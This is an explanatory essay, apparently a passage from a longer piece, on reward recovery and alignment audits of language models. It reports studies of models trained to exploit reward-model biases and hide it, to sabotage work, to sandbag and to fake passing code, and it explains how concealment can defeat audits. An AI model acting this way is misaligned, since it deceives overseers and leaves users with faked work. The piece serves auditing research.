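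None of these experiments included a policy like the CoinRun agent, which scored highly in training but pursued something else once the coin moved. Toxicity training could produce a similar policy, such as a model that avoids certain words but still writes politely worded threats. The researchers would need prompts on which a reward for avoiding those words and a reward for avoiding abuse favour different responses. They would then have to score the recovered reward by how well it predicts the model's choices on those prompts, even where those choices go against the training reward.

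## What can an audit based on reward recovery establish?

Suppose an auditor recovers a reward from a coding model's responses and finds that it gives 2 points for passing the tests and 0.1 for admitting that a task is impossible. The auditor could present these numbers as a summary of what training changed, as the reward the developer used, as a forecast of what the model will do elsewhere, or as the model's goal. These claims rest on different assumptions, and different evidence would refute them.

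| Claim about the recovered reward | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It summarises how training changed behaviour on these prompts | The auditor has the right earlier model for comparison and a fair sample of responses | It ranks fresh responses to similar prompts no better than a reward recovered from an unrelated model |
| It is the reward used in training | The auditor knows the algorithm, training came close to the best policy, and the method could have returned the true reward | Training records show that the grader ranked responses differently |
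| It predicts behaviour in new situations | Whatever guided the model on the audited prompts also guides it elsewhere | The auditor writes down a prediction for a new situation, and the model does something else |
| It is what the model is after | The model represents the outcome that the reward describes, and chooses responses because they lead to it | The model behaves the same way after it comes to believe that this no longer leads to the outcome |

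### Evidence for each claim

A summary is the easiest of these to support. The log-ratios describe the change exactly, but there is one for every response. A useful summary is shorter, such as a few weights on features like length or politeness, and it can be wrong. The reward that Bou and colleagues recovered captured only part of the change.

Experiments with known rewards, such as those by Beigi and colleagues, give some evidence that a method recovers the training reward. But no method can recover a reward that never affected the weights, such as the 100 points for response C in most runs of the earlier example. An auditor who works with the developer can often skip the inference and read the grader's code. Recovery is more useful when the auditor is an outsider, or when the rewards came from people whose preferences nobody wrote down.

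A reward can predict new behaviour without being the training reward. A reward for reaching the right-hand end does this in CoinRun. The four claims are therefore ordered by ambition, and a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones.

An auditor could test whether a recovered reward helps predict a model's behaviour by adapting a method from *Would this change your answer?* (2026). The paper gives an AI agent an interpretability tool and measures how much better it predicts a model's behaviour than an agent without the tool. The auditor would ask two agents what the model will do if some detail of the prompt changes, and show the recovered reward to only one. If that agent predicts no better than the other, the reward has added nothing to what an agent could predict from the prompt.

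Bou and colleagues count an audit as successful if training on the recovered reward reproduces the course and results of the original training. Success is evidence that the two rewards have similar effects in training, but the result would be the same whether or not the audited model had a goal. Bou and colleagues describe their method as a way to verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve". That claim about goals needs evidence from interventions, such as changing the number that represents the cheese's position in the maze network, or changing what a model believes about its grader.

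### Two models that differ on 1% of prompts

Suppose two models work as coding assistants. One does what it believes its developer wants, and the other does what it believes its grader rewards. On 99% of prompts, the developer and the grader both favour a working program, and the two models respond identically. On the other 1%, the requested program is impossible to write. The developer wants the model to say so, but the grader gives full marks to a program that fakes the result.

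If two models disagree on 1% of prompts and an auditor draws 100 prompts at random, the chance that the sample contains no disagreement is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The auditor then has the same data from both models, so any method will return the same reward for both. Another 37% of samples contain exactly one disagreement. A method that fits the data as a whole can get that prompt wrong and still be right on 99% of the sample, so it may treat the only informative response as noise.

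Testing more prompts makes the auditor more likely to find a disagreement, but rare disagreements require many more prompts. With 300 random prompts, the chance of missing every disagreement falls to about 5% if the authorities disagree on 1 prompt in 100. If they disagreed on only 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for the same assurance.

Real audits can run into this problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. Two learned from examples of mostly subtle sabotage, and they committed obvious sabotage in less than 1% of responses in ordinary users' coding sessions. An auditor had to distinguish the three saboteurs from two harmless models.

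An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit from about 700 starting instructions. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. This was because the averages also included many conversations with minor or erratic misbehaviour. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. A recovered reward also combines evidence from many responses into a few numbers, so it can hide rare but incriminating responses in the same way.

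An auditor who suspects that the grader rewards faked results can write prompts that ask for impossible programs. Suppose the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, and each follows its own authority 90% of the time. A fake is then nine times as likely from the model that follows the grader. If the audited model fakes nine out of ten such programs and admits failure once, the odds are about 43 million to one that it follows the grader. An auditor who sampled prompts at random would need about 1,000 to find ten on which the two kinds of model disagree.

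The recovered rewards now differ as well. If the reference policy faked and admitted failure equally often, and β is 1, the log-ratio for admitting failure is 2.2 points higher than the log-ratio for faking in the model that follows the developer, and 2.2 points lower in the model that follows the grader.

But the auditor has to suspect the grader before writing these prompts. A computer can search for prompts on which two candidate rewards favour different responses, but it can't find a conflict with an authority that nobody listed as a candidate.

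**Changing the model's beliefs.** An auditor can also make ordinary prompts informative by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. One copy believes that the grader rewards double quotation marks and the developer wants single ones, and the other believes the reverse. Almost any program with text in it can then help to show whether the model follows the grader or the developer, so the auditor no longer needs to find the rare prompts where the two really disagree.

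Suppose the auditor recovers a reward from each copy of the model that follows the grader, and finds a bonus for double quotation marks in the first and for single ones in the second. Both rewards summarise behaviour accurately, but neither style is the model's aim. The aim is the same in both copies, and the bonus differs because their beliefs differ. The audit's result would still apply only to the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a range of inputs, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation.

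### Misreading a match or a mismatch

A close match between the recovered reward and the training reward does not show that a model has good aims. If the grader scores a flawed answer above a better one on a few tasks, as in Christiano's objection to Turner, only a policy that optimises for the grader's approval will agree with the training reward on every task. An auditor who took a close match as reassurance would therefore prefer the model that exploits the grader's errors.

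Even with a perfect grader, a match between the recovered reward and the training reward on familiar prompts doesn't show what the model will do in other situations. The match is reassuring only if the training reward reflected what the designers intended and the audit included situations where a model pursuing the wrong goal would have behaved differently.

The opposite mistake is to take a mismatch as proof of bad aims when training just stopped early. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for running the tests before reporting a result and 1 point for admitting failure when a task is impossible. Before training, the model runs the tests half the time but admits failure only 5% of the time. Each kind of prompt has two possible responses, each with its own logit, and the learning rate and β are both 1.

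The average first update widens the gap between the two logits by 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability of the rewarded response. The gap grows by 0.5 for running the tests and about 0.1 for admitting failure. The grader rewarded both equally, but the model had less practice at admitting failure. If training stopped after this update, an auditor would recover a reward five times as large for running the tests as for admitting failure, and might report that the model had learned to care little about honesty.

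The developer can check whether training was merely unfinished by continuing it or looking at later checkpoints. If it was, both gaps should approach 1. If they don't, the auditor still has to rule out a wrong reference policy and a formula that doesn't fit the algorithm before suspecting the model's aims.

### The hidden-objectives auditing game

Reward recovery uses a model's outputs or their probabilities. Auditors with more access can also search the training data and examine the network's activations. The best-known test of what this extra access adds is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a Claude model with an objective they had chosen and challenged four teams to discover it.

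The objective was to exploit errors in reward models. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing invented biases, of which there were 52 according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. For instance, reward models supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

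An auditor who recovered a reward from this model's responses might find separate bonuses for chocolate, the odd variable names, and so on. That list could be accurate without showing what connects its items, which is that the model does whatever it believes reward models prefer. If the model then learned about a 53rd bias, an auditor with only the list would have no reason to expect any change, whereas one who had hypothesised the model's aim would expect it to exploit the new bias too.

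Three of the teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its responses, and failed despite extensive effort. The game doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

One successful technique used only the model's text. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's next message. When auditors had it write as the user, it sometimes revealed the objective. Other auditors used sparse autoencoders and found features related to the objective that were active even in response to harmless questions. Such a feature can connect behaviours that look unrelated from outside, such as chocolate in a recipe and an odd variable name.

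AI agents later played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not be representative of other audits.

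### The Llama replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents about the biases. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, with responses that exploited many biases preferred over responses that exploited few. They left five biases out of this stage to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had seen only in the documents.

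After DPO, the model exploited the five biases it had not practised more often than before. Supervised finetuning on the high-scoring responses alone instead produced a model that exploited the practised biases more than before but the other five less. This is a real case of the problem with the two coding assistants, because prompts about the practised biases would have shown an increase in both models, and only the other prompts showed that they had generalised in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that their filter had missed some examples in which a model could have exploited one of the five biases but didn't. Supervised finetuning would copy this restraint, while DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and both may have shown the same restraint.

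The researchers also tested whether the model sought high scores in general. They showed it news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, for example for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model trying to please reward models should adopt the preference more often when it is attributed to them. The original Claude model's tendency to do this grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model's grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The Llama model may therefore have learned to exploit the biases in the documents without acquiring a general aim of pleasing reward models.

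The Llama model was also better at concealing its biases. After training in concealment, it almost never admitted to them, even when questioners knew about them. In the original game, having the model write the user's next message had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete an unfinished sentence about the assistant had done so in 11.4%. Neither technique worked on the Llama model after this training.

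The model's activations still held some evidence of its objective. The researchers summed each feature's activation at the start of the model's turn and examined the 20 strongest features. One was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as a country's population in brackets, needless decimal places or a film recommendation. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the biases. But before this training, the feature had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't. To show that the feature causes the behaviour, they would also need to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

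### Audits of other planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hindered with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. With the stronger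 kind, the agent did slightly better without them. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

In *AuditBench*, evidence from a tool did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this trick. A recovered reward could cause the same problem, since an auditor may see a large weight on a feature and not think of the behaviour behind it. None of the benchmark's tools recovers a reward, so its results don't show whether such a tool would help. Adding one would test reward recovery as an auditing method more fairly than asking whether it can reproduce a reward its users already know.

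The results also depend on how researchers made the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time, one of which had lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. Using the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into likely next words, they found more words related to the behaviour in the undamaged model. Across 19 such models, the tool's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test (correlation of 0.76).

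Damaged test models could therefore make a tool look worse than it is. But *AuditBench* warns that test models could also make a tool look better than it is, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that are easier to find than those of an aim that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that tools for examining activations, such as models that describe them in words, do not yet give auditing agents clear gains.

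These success rates affect how reassuring a clean audit is. Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, this gives "some assurance". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the auditors find 58% of hidden goals, but only to about 8% if they find 22%. Both figures assume that auditors find real hidden goals as often as planted ones.

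Audits also produce false alarms. In a blind test reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models that hid their abilities initially classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

### Hypotheses and comparisons between checkpoints

Reward recovery can be useful even if it never establishes a model's goals. It can reduce thousands of responses to a short list of features that training seems to have favoured, including some that nobody may have thought to look for. The auditor can treat each feature as a hypothesis and write prompts to test it. For example, if a recovered reward includes a bonus for long answers, the auditor can ask questions whose best answer is a single word.

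Where several rewards fit the data, the auditor can next try prompts on which they disagree. The uncertainty estimates of Bou and colleagues could also help identify prompts on which the recovered reward is unreliable. The auditor can also use a recovered reward to sort individual responses and read the most extreme ones, as the human auditor did with the saboteurs' conversations. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on an average, and even a roughly correct reward may rank the important responses near the top.

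The case for comparing checkpoints is stronger, because some errors cancel. If an auditor recovers a reward from an early and a late checkpoint with the same β and the same reference policy, the difference between the two is

β × log(π_late / π_ref) − β × log(π_early / π_ref) = β × log(π_late / π_early)

The reference policy cancels out when an auditor compares the rewards recovered from two checkpoints. An auditor who used the wrong reference policy would get both rewards wrong but would still describe the change between the checkpoints correctly. Neither checkpoint has to be the best policy for any particular reward, because the comparison only summarises how behaviour changed.

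Højmark and colleagues suggest a similar use for their measurement. If, during training, a model suddenly becomes more likely to follow the grader over its developer, the grader may have begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. They have not yet tested whether this warning would come early enough to be useful.

A change in the recovered reward between checkpoints still needs an explanation. In the example of the grader that valued running tests and admitting failure equally, the recovered bonus for admitting failure would rise from 0.1 towards 1 as training continued, even though the grader and its standards stayed the same. An auditor who saw only the rise might think that the model had acquired a new concern for honesty. To check, the auditor would have to test the model where honesty no longer earns a reward, or change what the model believes the grader wants.
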